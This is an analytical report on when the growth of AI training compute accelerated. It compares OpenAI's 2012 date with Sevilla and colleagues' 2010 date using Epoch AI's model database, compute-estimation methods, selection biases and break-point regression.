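# When did AI training compute speed up? Re-dating the deep-learning break with larger model databases

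## Training compute, doubling times and the 2012 date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For decades it grew about as fast as computer hardware improved. Then it began to grow much faster, though researchers disagree about when. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which the company extended with older systems in 2019, put the change at about 2012, the year of the image-recognition network AlexNet. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 123 systems and preferred 2010. They also proposed that unusually large models began a separate trend in late 2015.

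The comparison between 2010 and 2012 rests on that set of about 120 systems. The set has since grown into *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. But the later analyses of hundreds of models assume the 2010 date and start their trend lines there, so their larger samples do not show which year is right.

### Counting operations and fitting lines

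Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which here is a single addition or multiplication. In principle the count covers only the final training run. Developers often train a model several times while they look for good settings, but researchers generally do not report the compute used in those trials, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the 2022 paper by its own authors.

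OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or roughly 10^20 operations. AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, needed far less than one petaflop/s-day. OpenAI multiplied the cards' peak speed by the training time, assumed that they achieved a third of that peak, and estimated about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A direct count of the network's operations gave 4.7 × 10^17. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published five years later, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

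On an ordinary chart with AlphaGo Zero at the top, AlexNet and everything before it would lie flat along the bottom edge. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of compute, so that each step up the axis is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Anything that multiplies by the same factor every year then follows a straight line. A log-linear fit is the straight line that runs closest to the points:

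log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the publication date in years, and b is the slope in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Doubling a number adds 0.301 to its base-ten logarithm, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 ÷ b. At a slope of 0.6 OOM per year, compute doubles every 6.0 months and grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, each year. At a slope of 0.3, it doubles about once a year.

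Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months and 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, which are three ways of stating the same rate.

### Kinks and jumps

A trend can break by changing its slope (a kink), its level (a jump), or both at once. Suppose models use 10^15 FLOP in year zero and the old trend adds 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, so that compute would reach 10^16 FLOP in year five. If a kink in year zero raises the slope to 0.6, compute reaches 10^18 FLOP in year five instead. It also reaches 10^18 in year five if the slope stays at 0.2 but a jump in year zero raises compute a hundredfold, to 10^17. Someone who looked only at year five could not tell the kink from the jump. By year ten, compute is 10^21 FLOP after the kink and 10^19 after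 the jump.

Of the two, kinks are harder to date, because the scatter among models hides a change of slope for years. In this example, the new line is only 0.4 OOM (a factor of 2.5) above the old one a year after the kink, and real models scatter much more than that. Two systems in OpenAI's 2018 sample appeared about a month apart in late 2013. One was an image network from a study of how such networks work inside, and the other was DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. OpenAI estimates that the first took about 230 times as much compute as the second.

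Sevilla and colleagues saw a kink in their data between the slow period and the fast one, but no noticeable discontinuity. They wrote that it is not clear when the faster period starts.

### How OpenAI arrived at 2012

"AI and Compute," the 2018 OpenAI post by Amodei and Hernandez, plotted 15 systems, chosen because they were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail for an estimate. Along the trend line, compute doubled every 3.4 months. (The first version of the post gave 3.5 months, as a copy of the original wording at AI Impacts shows, and some later work uses that figure.) OpenAI compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, compute would have grown 7-fold over the period, instead of more than 300,000-fold.

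A doubling time of 3.4 months corresponds to about 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 11 to 12, which OpenAI rounded to 10. The end points alone give almost the same rate. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 62 months at 3.4 months each, and AlexNet (September 2012) and AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) are 61 months apart. The rate therefore describes the growth between these two systems fairly well, and the other 13 systems do little to change it.

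The 2018 chart begins with AlexNet in 2012, so a line fitted to its data gives the growth rate from 2012 onward but cannot show whether growth was slower before then. When OpenAI wrote that compute had grown exponentially "since 2012", the year marked the start of its sample.

OpenAI gave a hardware reason for treating the years before 2012 as a separate era. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. OpenAI wrote that using them for machine learning was uncommon before 2012, which made any of the results on its chart difficult to achieve. This is a sensible reason to expect slower growth in earlier years, but it does not identify a particular year, because practices become common gradually. Sevilla and colleagues also dispute this history.

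The post's other eras also mark changes in how people trained models. From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100, and after that, new ways of splitting up the work and specialised chips raised the limits again. OpenAI drew a single straight line through all of these periods and did not claim that the slope changed at each boundary.

In November 2019, Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI published an addendum with the older systems that the comparison had lacked. Sevilla and colleagues count ten papers in the addendum, though its chart labels eleven systems. The systems range from the perceptron, an early neural network that OpenAI dates to 1959, to networks that read handwritten digits around 2010. Compute in this older group doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. OpenAI concluded that the data show "two distinct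 eras", with the 3.4-month doubling starting in about 2012.

No plausible error in the early estimates could explain the difference in growth rates between the two eras. The early estimates are rough, and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. But a tenfold error at one end of a 53-year trend line would change its slope by only about 0.02 OOM a year, while the two eras' growth rates are 0.15 and 1.06 OOM a year.

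OpenAI's addendum kept 2012 as the dividing line and described the growth on either side of it. It did not estimate the boundary or report a comparison with other years. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) did estimate a date, by trying many candidate break points and keeping the one with the lowest Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It then repeated the search on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how far the date moved.

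One analysis looked for a slowdown in compute growth among frontier models, defined as those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. With two outlying Go programs excluded, the best estimate for the date of a slowdown was January 2018, and estimates from resampled data ranged from October 2016 to August 2019. That range spans nearly three years, even though the period has far more models than the years around 2010.

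Epoch AI also required at least ten models on each side of any candidate break. AlexNet could not have qualified under this rule in 2018, because the data then included no earlier systems. The addendum made it possible in principle to search for a break, but with about 26 points over six decades, the search would have returned a wide range of dates.

As others repeated the finding, they dropped its qualifications. Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote in *AI and Compute*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that AlexNet's release in 2012 sparked interest in deep learning and that the compute demands of top models began to climb after that. That may be true, but OpenAI's data are equally compatible with a climb that started two years earlier.

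### The three trends of the 2022 paper

Sevilla and colleagues had about five times as many systems as OpenAI's two samples combined. They also divided them differently, splitting the models after 2015 into a large-scale group, which used much more compute than other models from around the same time, and a regular-scale group, which contains most of the rest. The table below shows their main results, with the last column derived from the doubling times.

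| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

The second and third trends overlap. According to the paper, training compute for regular-scale models kept growing at its earlier rate after 2015, while compute for large-scale models started about two orders of magnitude higher and grew more slowly. In the terms used above, the 2010 change is a kink, and the 2015 change is a jump limited to the large-scale models.

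The intervals support some of these claims better than others. The range for the years before 2010 is far from the range for regular-scale models afterwards, so the speed-up is not in doubt. The ranges for regular-scale and large-scale models overlap, and Sevilla and colleagues say the slower growth of the large models may be noise. Epoch AI called the division into three eras one of the paper's "more speculative contributions" and placed the start of the deep-learning era somewhere between 2010 and 2012.

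The counts in the table also need some care. Elsewhere, the paper reports 77 regular-scale models from 2010 onward and 72 from 2012 onward, and it counts 19 large-scale models where the headline table has 16. The doubling times hardly change with these differences, or when the fast period begins in 2012 instead of 2010. The choice of 2010 is therefore based on the history of the field, and neither year is an estimate from the compute data.

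### What the date does to a forecast

Forecasters have used these trends to estimate how long the growth can last, and they disagree mostly because they assume different growth rates. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months. Allowing for falling hardware prices, he calculated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would rise from about $10 million to $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. He concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

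Lohn and Musser projected that if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months at constant prices, a single training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend had to break and might already have broken, since GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days in 2020, when the trend implied 20,000. A six-month doubling time would delay these limits. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* repeated Carey's exercise with the 2022 figures and found that the fast trend could continue for about 8, 12 or 18 more years, depending on how quickly computing became cheaper.

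Moving the start of the trend by two years barely changes these rates, but it changes the period of past growth that a forecaster relies on. In early 2022, the fast trend had lasted about ten years by OpenAI's 2012 date and about twelve by Epoch AI's 2010 date. Epoch AI needed a boundary because it estimated one growth rate from models after 2010 and another from earlier models, then assumed that growth would return to the earlier rate. A system from 2011 counts as evidence about the boom if the trend began in 2010, but about normal conditions if it began in 2012.

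For forecasting, the number of breaks matters more than their exact dates. OpenAI counted one change of pace in about sixty years, so a forecaster could reasonably think another is unlikely within the next decade. Sevilla and colleagues counted two in seventy years, both after 2009 and less than six years apart. A forecaster who accepts their count should expect the current trend to be less durable. If the large models of late 2015 were only the high end of normal variation, there was just one change.

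## How the larger databases choose models and estimate their compute

Whether the speed-up appears in 2010 or 2012 depends partly on which systems researchers include and how much training compute they assign to each. Both steps involve judgement, because no complete list of AI systems exists and papers often leave out the training compute.

### Getting into the database

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues included a system only if it had a learning component, came with experimental results and advanced the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, or use in a notable setting. AlexNet easily qualifies because it learned from labelled photographs, won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and was described in a paper that has far more than 1,000 citations.

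Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement to choose systems published from 2020 on, because these had had little time to collect citations. They found candidates in literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets, the most-cited papers of leading conferences and suggestions from individuals. Before fitting any trend, they dropped a few systems with unusually low compute.

Epoch AI has since changed its rules, and a system now needs only reliable documentation, a learning component and an actual training run, according to the *Inclusion* page of the database's documentation. Epoch AI includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine from the early 1950s that has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. It excludes a theoretical work on machines of the same kind because that work reports no trained model.

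Notability is now a separate label. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, achieved a state-of-the-art result, is historically significant or cost more than $1 million to train. Epoch AI's staff can also add models they consider equally notable. It is unclear when Epoch AI raised the citation threshold. Its page presenting the database still lists 1,000, and its *Changelog* does not mention the increase.

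The cost criterion is the change most likely to affect a trend line. Training cost depends largely on compute, so a model can now count as notable because it used a lot of compute, which was not possible under the 2022 criteria. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that used the most compute. Both rules favour large models, and in practice they apply mostly to recent ones.

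### Two ways to estimate compute

When developers report their training compute, Epoch AI enters their figure. Otherwise it mainly uses the two methods that OpenAI set out in 2018. The first counts operations:

compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The network takes one example and produces an answer in a forward pass. The training program then works out how to adjust each connection in a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. Together, the two passes take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone.

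A forward pass through AlexNet takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 1.5 billion operations. Training takes three times that, or 4.5 billion operations per image. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images, using each one 90 times, so it processed 108 million images in total. Training therefore took 486 petaFLOP (one petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). OpenAI gives 470, presumably because it rounded the inputs it published.

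The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. AlexNet's two graphics cards each had a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. At 33% utilisation over 5.5 days (475,200 seconds), they would carry out 496 petaFLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 500.

The two results for AlexNet differ by only about 6%, but the second depends on a guessed utilisation rate. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI's guide behind the 2022 dataset, reports rates between 30% and 75% in its own tests on single graphics cards. At 75%, the hardware estimate for AlexNet would be about 1,100 petaFLOP. Measured rates are rare, and Epoch AI's *Records*, which lists how often each database field is filled in, shows this kind of utilisation for only 63 of 3,731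 models.

When authors do not name their chips, the guide recommends using the average peak speed of the graphics cards in that year's papers, from a table based on 35 publications. The table starts in 2012, so it cannot fill gaps for the two years in dispute.

For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information (*Estimation*). Counting also suits old systems, whose papers often describe the network but not the computer. OpenAI rebuilt some older systems in code to count their operations automatically.

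Neither method works well for recent commercial models whose developers publish almost nothing. For some of these, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It uses models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then reads off the compute that would match the undisclosed model's score.

### How large the errors are

For systems after 2012, OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, a stricter target than for earlier systems. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two. They based this on a comparison in the guide, where Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models and got results that never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. To include this uncertainty in their growth rates, they refitted each trend on 1,000 random resamples and multiplied every estimate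 by a random number between one half and two.

A factor of two is probably too optimistic for the early systems. Researchers can compare the two methods only on well-documented models, and both results can be wrong if a paper leaves out part of the training. Sevilla and colleagues also used the same factor for systems from the 1950s as for those from 2021.

Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence labels, which it has defined as 90% intervals since June 2024. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, gives examples. An estimate is "confident" if a company states in a technical paper how many chips it used and for how long. It is "likely" if the number of chips comes from a detailed leak or from an engineer on a podcast,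 and "speculative" if it is based on other models with similar abilities. GPT-4, an important model in recent trends, is labeled "speculative" because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

Another way to judge the errors is to compare OpenAI's figures with those in Epoch AI's chart of notable models since 2010. The two agree within a factor of 1.5 for most of the systems that OpenAI worked through in its appendix. An exception is Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014. OpenAI estimated 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP by counting operations and 8.1 × 10^18 from the hardware, while Epoch AI lists 5.6 × 10^19, about seven times as much. OpenAI's two estimates were close to each other, so comparing them would not have revealed a difference this large. The gap is even larger for AlphaGo Zero, where the two sources disagree over whether to count the games it played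 against itself.

Agreement between the two lists can also be misleading, because some of Epoch AI's figures seem to come from OpenAI. OpenAI gave only upper limits for three methods from 2013 and 2014 (Word2Vec, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks). These limits, converted to FLOP, match the entries in Epoch AI's chart to two digits. Epoch AI therefore seems to have recorded upper limits as estimates, which would overstate the compute these systems used. Three entries among hundreds hardly affect a growth rate, but they would matter more in a study of the few years around 2012.

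The dates contain errors too. If Epoch AI knows only the year of publication, it enters 1 July, which can be wrong by up to six months. That error is trivial for a trend over sixty years, but it matters for a disagreement of about two years.

### From 25 systems to 3,731 models

The database has grown quickly, but published totals count different things. Some cover all years and others start in 2010, and many models in the full database have no compute estimate.

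| Latest data | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | About 25 | Systems with compute estimates, from 1959 on |
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | 123 | Systems with compute estimates, from 1952 on |
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | 333 | Notable models with compute estimates, from 2010 on |
| September 2025 | Epoch AI | 428 | Notable models with compute estimates, from 2010 on |
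| November 2026 | Epoch AI | 1,429 | All models with compute estimates |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | 3,731 | All models |

The 2022 paper had 98 models from 2010 onward, so the comparable increase is from 98 to 333 and then to 428. These additions don't affect the slow trend before 2010, which rests on 19 systems spread over 58 years, or about one every three years. A trend line through so few points can show that growth was slow, but its height just before 2010 is very uncertain.

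The full database now has more old systems. In June 2026 it contained 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. But Epoch AI describes its coverage of the early period as "quite sparse", especially outside deep learning. It took the early entries from textbooks and reviews instead of searching systematically. Its 2024 analysis and current chart both leave these entries out.

The databases also have few models from the disputed years. Sevilla and colleagues had seven systems from 2010 and 2011, and Epoch AI's chart has ten, though it includes more than four times as many models overall. Those ten come from six institutions, and one Swiss laboratory, IDSIA, produced four of the five from 2011. If its researchers trained unusually large or small networks for the time, the data for that year would be unrepresentative.

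### Biases that move the date

An error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same number does not change growth rates or the date of a break, because it moves all the points on a logarithmic chart up or down together. An error that affects one period more than the other can shift the date.

Suppose the break is the point where the slow trend line and the fast one cross. From the doubling times in the 2022 paper, the slow line rises by about 0.17 OOM a year and the fast one by about 0.63. The gap between them therefore changes by 0.46 OOM a year. If the whole fast line is too high or too low by some amount, the crossing date moves by

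shift in years = error in OOM ÷ 0.46

Shifting one trend line up or down by a factor of 2 (0.30 OOM) moves the estimated date of the break by about eight months, a factor of 3 by about a year, and a factor of 10 by just over two years. An error in one line's level can therefore move the date by the full gap between 2010 and 2012, even if both growth rates are exactly right.

Missing papers could cause such an error. Sevilla and colleagues expected little-cited papers from many decades ago to be harder to find than recent ones, and little-cited work tends to use less compute. If the sample lacks small systems from before 2010, adding them would lower the slow line, and the fast line would cross it earlier.

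Small models from after 2010 have the opposite effect on the date. They lower the fast line, so it crosses the slow one later. Epoch AI's chart contains many of them. Of its 24 models from 2018, nine have compute estimates below that of AlexNet, which was six years older. Several of the nine are language models that researchers trained on small standard datasets, where a modest network could still set a record.

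Small models enter the database unevenly across the years. The full database has 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018 and 2,337 from 2018 on. If the added small models are concentrated in the later years, they lower the later end of the fast line and make growth look slower.

Commercial secrecy also affects the most recent data. Sevilla and colleagues noted that they had less data on closed commercial systems, and that companies might not publish their largest models. If missing models had no effect in 2010 but left the trend line at a third of its true value by 2022, the slope would be too low by about 0.04 OOM a year, and true growth of 4.3 times a year would look like 3.9. The line would still be correct in 2010, so the estimated date of a break near then would barely move. The cost criterion has the opposite effect on the slope, because it adds expensive recent models.

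A more basic worry is that researchers chose old and new systems for different reasons. Textbooks mention early systems for their influence, which did not require much compute, while many recent models are in the database because they set records or cost a lot to train. This could exaggerate the speed-up but could not have created it. The difference in slope adds up to 4.6 orders of magnitude over ten years, a factor of about 40,000, which is too large to be a plausible selection effect. But selection could plausibly shift the level of compute by a factor of three, which would be enough to move the break by a year.

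### What the 2022 paper expected from a larger sample

Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger sample, of 1,000 systems for example, to include a greater share of little-cited, low-budget work. If the additions were spread evenly over time, only the level of the trend lines would change. But because old papers are harder to find, they expected the estimated doubling time before 2010 to become slightly longer. For recent years, they predicted a lower level and a shorter doubling time, because the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly than the rest and would make up a smaller part of the sample.

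The prediction of a shorter doubling time has not clearly come true. With more than three times as many estimates, Epoch AI found in 2024 that compute had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, compared with 4.4 in the 2022 data. This lengthens the doubling time from 5.6 months to 5.9, a change well within the uncertainty. The current chart is inconclusive because its headline gives a factor of 4.4 a year and its results table gives 4.7.

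One reason may be that the prediction covered only some of the effects of a larger sample. Reducing the share of large, slower-growing models shortens the doubling time, but adding many small models from the most recent years lengthens it. Sevilla and colleagues applied this second argument only to the years before 2010. The sample also did not grow as they had imagined, because Epoch AI's trend analyses still use only notable models. In a separate forecast of model numbers, Epoch AI warned that well below the frontier, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections from the notable set.

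For the years before 2010, Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) used the larger database and reported that training compute doubled roughly every two years. That figure is too rounded to show a slight change from the 21.3 months in the 2022 paper. Giattino and Samborska, in *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, gave about 21 months, which would mean no change. They may have repeated the 2022 figure instead of fitting a new line, since the two are almost identical.

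## Where the fitted trend changes slope

Sevilla and colleagues picked a year, fitted one line to the systems before it and another to the systems from that year on, and then repeated this with a different year. This gives a growth rate for each side of the split, but it does not show in which year growth sped up. The heights of the fitted lines are weak, indirect evidence for 2010 or slightly earlier rather than 2012.

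### Two splits with nearly the same slopes

Before fitting any trends, Sevilla and colleagues removed systems whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems published within 18 months of them. Both splits use the 117 systems that remained.

Their intervals come from a bootstrap of 1,000 refits on random resamples, with every compute estimate multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2. The table shows the results for all systems, including the large-scale ones. R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for.

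| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Compute at start and end of line (FLOP) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3) | 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 | 0.77 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) | 1 × 10^4 to 3 × 10^15 | 0.83 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) | 1 × 10^15 to 6 × 10^22 | 0.70 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) | 1 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^22 | 0.58 |

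The slopes barely depend on which year is chosen as the start of the fast period, so they can't be used to decide between 2010 and 2012. Starting the fast period in 2012 instead of 2010 lowers its slope from 0.645 to 0.634 OOM a year. Over ten years, that is a difference of about 30% in a total increase of more than a millionfold. The slow period's doubling time changes a little more, but each estimate lies well inside the other's interval.

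This stability is weak evidence about the date because only seven of the 98 systems in the longer fast period drop out when it starts in 2012. Most of the others are much more recent. Another table in the paper lists 20 systems from 2010 to 2016 and 79 from 2016 to 2022. The later systems determine the slope, so it would be much the same whichever year growth sped up.

R² depends partly on the length of the period, so it is not a fair way to compare the 2010 and 2012 splits. The fast line has a higher R² from 2010 (0.70) than from 2012 (0.58), but a line has less growth to explain over ten years than over twelve, so the same scatter around it produces a lower R². If the systems were spread evenly over time, shortening the period by two years would alone reduce R² from 0.70 to about 0.6. The slow line has a higher R² with the 2012 split, which makes its period longer. A fair comparison would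 add up the squared errors around both lines for each split, which is possible because both splits use the same 117 systems.

The bootstrap does not measure uncertainty in the date either, because all 1,000 samples kept the same split. The random factor between ½ and 2 is also much smaller than the real differences among systems. In Epoch AI's chart of notable models, those from 2018 alone range from about 10^15 to 10^22 FLOP.

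### The systems from 2010 and 2011

The slopes hardly change, but the heights of the lines do. With the seven extra systems, the slow line ends at 3 × 10^15 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^14, which is 15 times as high. Two more years of growth at the old rate would have raised it only 2.2-fold. The seven systems used a lot of compute for their time and sit at the late end of the line, so they tilt it, raising its right end and lowering its left end, in 1952, from 3 × 10^4 to 1 × 10^4 FLOP.

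The table below compares the ten systems from these two years in Epoch AI's chart with the old trend. The trend is extended from 2 × 10^14 FLOP at the start of 2010, doubling every 21.3 months. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Old trend (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward NN | May 2010 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 1.5 |
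| iCCCP | June 2010 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 4.6 |
| Pooling CNN (NORB) | September 2010 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 5.7 |
| Pooling CNN (Caltech 101) | September 2010 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 4.6 |
| RNN LM | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 200 |
| Deep Autoencoders | April 2011 | 3.7 × 10^16 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 110 |
| High Performance CNN (NORB) | July 2011 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^14 | 71 |
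| CNN Committee (MNIST) | September 2011 | 5.2 × 10^16 | 3.9 × 10^14 | 130 |
| CNN Committee (NIST) | September 2011 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 3.9 × 10^14 | 67 |
| CNN committee (traffic sign) | October 2011 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 4.0 × 10^14 | 2.5 |

All ten are above the old trend. Five are within a factor of six of it, close enough that errors in the compute estimates could explain much of the gap. The other five used 67 to 200 times as much compute as the old trend predicts, which is more than the error Epoch AI allows even for its "speculative" estimates.

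Systems from before 2010 were also widely scattered around the slow line. If their dates were spread evenly, an R² of 0.77 means that they typically missed it by about 1.5 OOM, or a factor of 35. A system 200 times above the line is therefore unusual but not extraordinary, and does not by itself show that the fast trend had begun by late 2010.

The ten systems together are stronger evidence than any one of them. On average they lie 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) above the old trend, a factor of 19. But the trend's height in 2010 is uncertain, because the line is fitted to only 19 scattered systems and a fitted line is least certain at its ends. Its standard error there (the typical size of the error) is about 0.7 OOM. Including the scatter of the ten systems raises the standard error of the gap to about 0.9 OOM.

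The gap is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors, less than the two that researchers usually require. Even that figure depends on the ten systems being independent, although four come from one laboratory, IDSIA. The systems are consistent with the fast trend having already started, but they could also be a late run of large systems under the old trend.

The yearly medians in the same chart are just as hard to read:

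| Year | Systems | Median compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| 2011 | 5 | 2.6 × 10^16 |
| 2012 | 8 | 2.9 × 10^17 |
| 2013 | 10 | about 8 × 10^16 |

Median training compute rose about 22-fold in 2011 and 11-fold in 2012, then fell by more than two-thirds in 2013. On the fast trend, it would have risen only about fourfold a year. The fall in 2013 suggests that both earlier jumps depend heavily on which few systems are in the chart, though someone looking for a sudden change could pick either one.

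### Where the two lines meet

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trend lines before and after each split, so the lines need not meet. With the split at 2012, the slow line ends at 3 × 10^15 FLOP and the fast line starts at 1 × 10^17, about 33 times higher. With the split at 2010, the gap is only fivefold. Taken at face value, the 2012 split requires a large jump as well as a change of slope, while the 2010 split is closer to a change of slope alone.

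If the trend had no jump, the break should be where the lines cross. Both fast lines start above the end of the slow line, so the crossing lies before the split:

years before the split = log₁₀(gap) ÷ (fast slope − slow slope)

For the 2012 split, the two fitted lines are a factor of 33 apart at the start of 2012, or 1.52 OOM. Their slopes are 0.634 and 0.184 OOM a year, so the gap shrinks by 0.450 OOM for each year before that. The lines therefore meet 3.4 years earlier, in mid-2008. The next table gives the results of this calculation for both splits, with and without the large-scale models.

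| Split | Systems in the fast group | Gap at the split | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | All | 5-fold | Mid-2008 |
| 2010 | Regular-scale | 2-fold | Spring 2009 |
| 2012 | All | 33-fold | Mid-2008 |
| 2012 | Regular-scale | 13-fold | Mid-2009 |

All four crossings fall between about mid-2008 and mid-2009, including the two from lines split at 2012. If the trend is continuous, the crossings favour the earlier of the two proposed dates and put the change slightly before it. They are more informative than the slopes alone, but several things could shift them.

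The paper gives the ends of the fitted lines to a single digit, so "1 × 10^15" could mean anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10^15. Rounding alone could move the dates at which the lines cross to anywhere between late 2007 and late 2009.

The exact date of the 2012 split is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that the values at the ends of the lines apply on 1 January of the split year. This fits the 2010 split, because growth from 1 × 10^15 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP at the fitted rate takes about 12.1 years, and the data end in February 2022, about 12.1 years after the start of 2010. It doesn't fit the 2012 split, because growth from 1 × 10^17 FLOP takes only 9.1 years, which puts the starting point at about the end of 2012.

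The number of systems also suggests that the split may fall late in 2012. The paper counts 93 systems from AlexNet's publication in September 2012 onward, but only 91 in the group that supposedly begins in January of that year. Different treatment of outliers might also explain this. If the split does fall late in 2012, some of the seven systems that change sides date from that year, and AlexNet could be among them. The crossings for this split would also move about a year later, to between mid-2009 and mid-2010, still closer to 2010 than to 2012.

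A bigger problem is that few systems determine the slow line. A standard error of 0.7 OOM in its height produces a standard error of about 1.5 years in the crossing date, so a rough 95% interval around 2009 would run from 2006 to 2012. This interval includes both proposed dates, even before allowing for uncertainty in the fast line or bias in the choice of systems. The four crossings agree closely because they use almost the same data, so their agreement doesn't show that the date is well known.

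Finally, the level of the trend may have jumped abruptly. A laboratory that moves training from ordinary processors to graphics cards can increase its compute many times over from one paper to the next. If enough laboratories did this at about the same time, the resulting jump would put the crossing point earlier than any real change.

Requiring two fitted lines to meet can put the change in slope at an implausible date. This happens with the record-setting models, those that used more compute than every earlier system. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a slow line to ten of them, ending at 3 × 10^14 FLOP in 2009, and a fast line to seven later ones, starting 200 times higher at 6 × 10^16 FLOP. These lines would meet in about 2007 or earlier, but a change that early is hard to believe when all the evidence for it comes from later systems. Either record-setting compute jumped, or seven systems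 are too few to determine the fast line.

### How to estimate an unknown date

A direct test would make the date part of the model. The simplest version is a single line with one kink:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − k)

Here k is the date of the kink. Before k, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After k, the slope is b + d, and the line does not jump at k. For any fixed k, ordinary least squares gives the other three numbers. The researcher tries many values of k, for example every month from 2005 to 2015, and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

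Other fields routinely use this method. *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models* (2026) uses it to find the bend in a curve of model complexity, and *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses it to date a change in the concentration of a gas. For measurements at Jungfraujoch, a research station in the Swiss Alps, the ethane study gives an interval from about August 2005 to March 2007 for the break. Excluding 10% of the record at each end from the search, instead of 5%, moved the limits by less than two months. The argument about 2010 and 2012 lacks an interval like this.

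The ethane study did not allow the trend to jump at a break, because a sudden jump in the gas's concentration would be unrealistic. That assumption is harder to defend for training compute. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025) notes that it is sometimes natural to expect the level to change along with the slope at a break. A test for compute should therefore fit the trend both with and without a jump.

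Allowing the fitted trend to jump as well as change slope can make the date of a break much less certain. When Epoch AI did this for the later slowdown among frontier models, the best estimate moved by only seven months, but the interval widened from under three years to almost six.

To compare candidate dates, a researcher could use the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). If every candidate model has the same number of parameters, BIC ranks the dates exactly as the sum of squared errors does. The difference between two dates is then

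BIC difference = n × ln(larger error sum ÷ smaller error sum)

where n is the number of systems and ln is the natural logarithm. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, treats differences below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong. With 117 systems, a difference of 5 requires one date to have an error sum about 4.4% larger than the other. The published R² values do not show whether 2010 and 2012 differ by that much.

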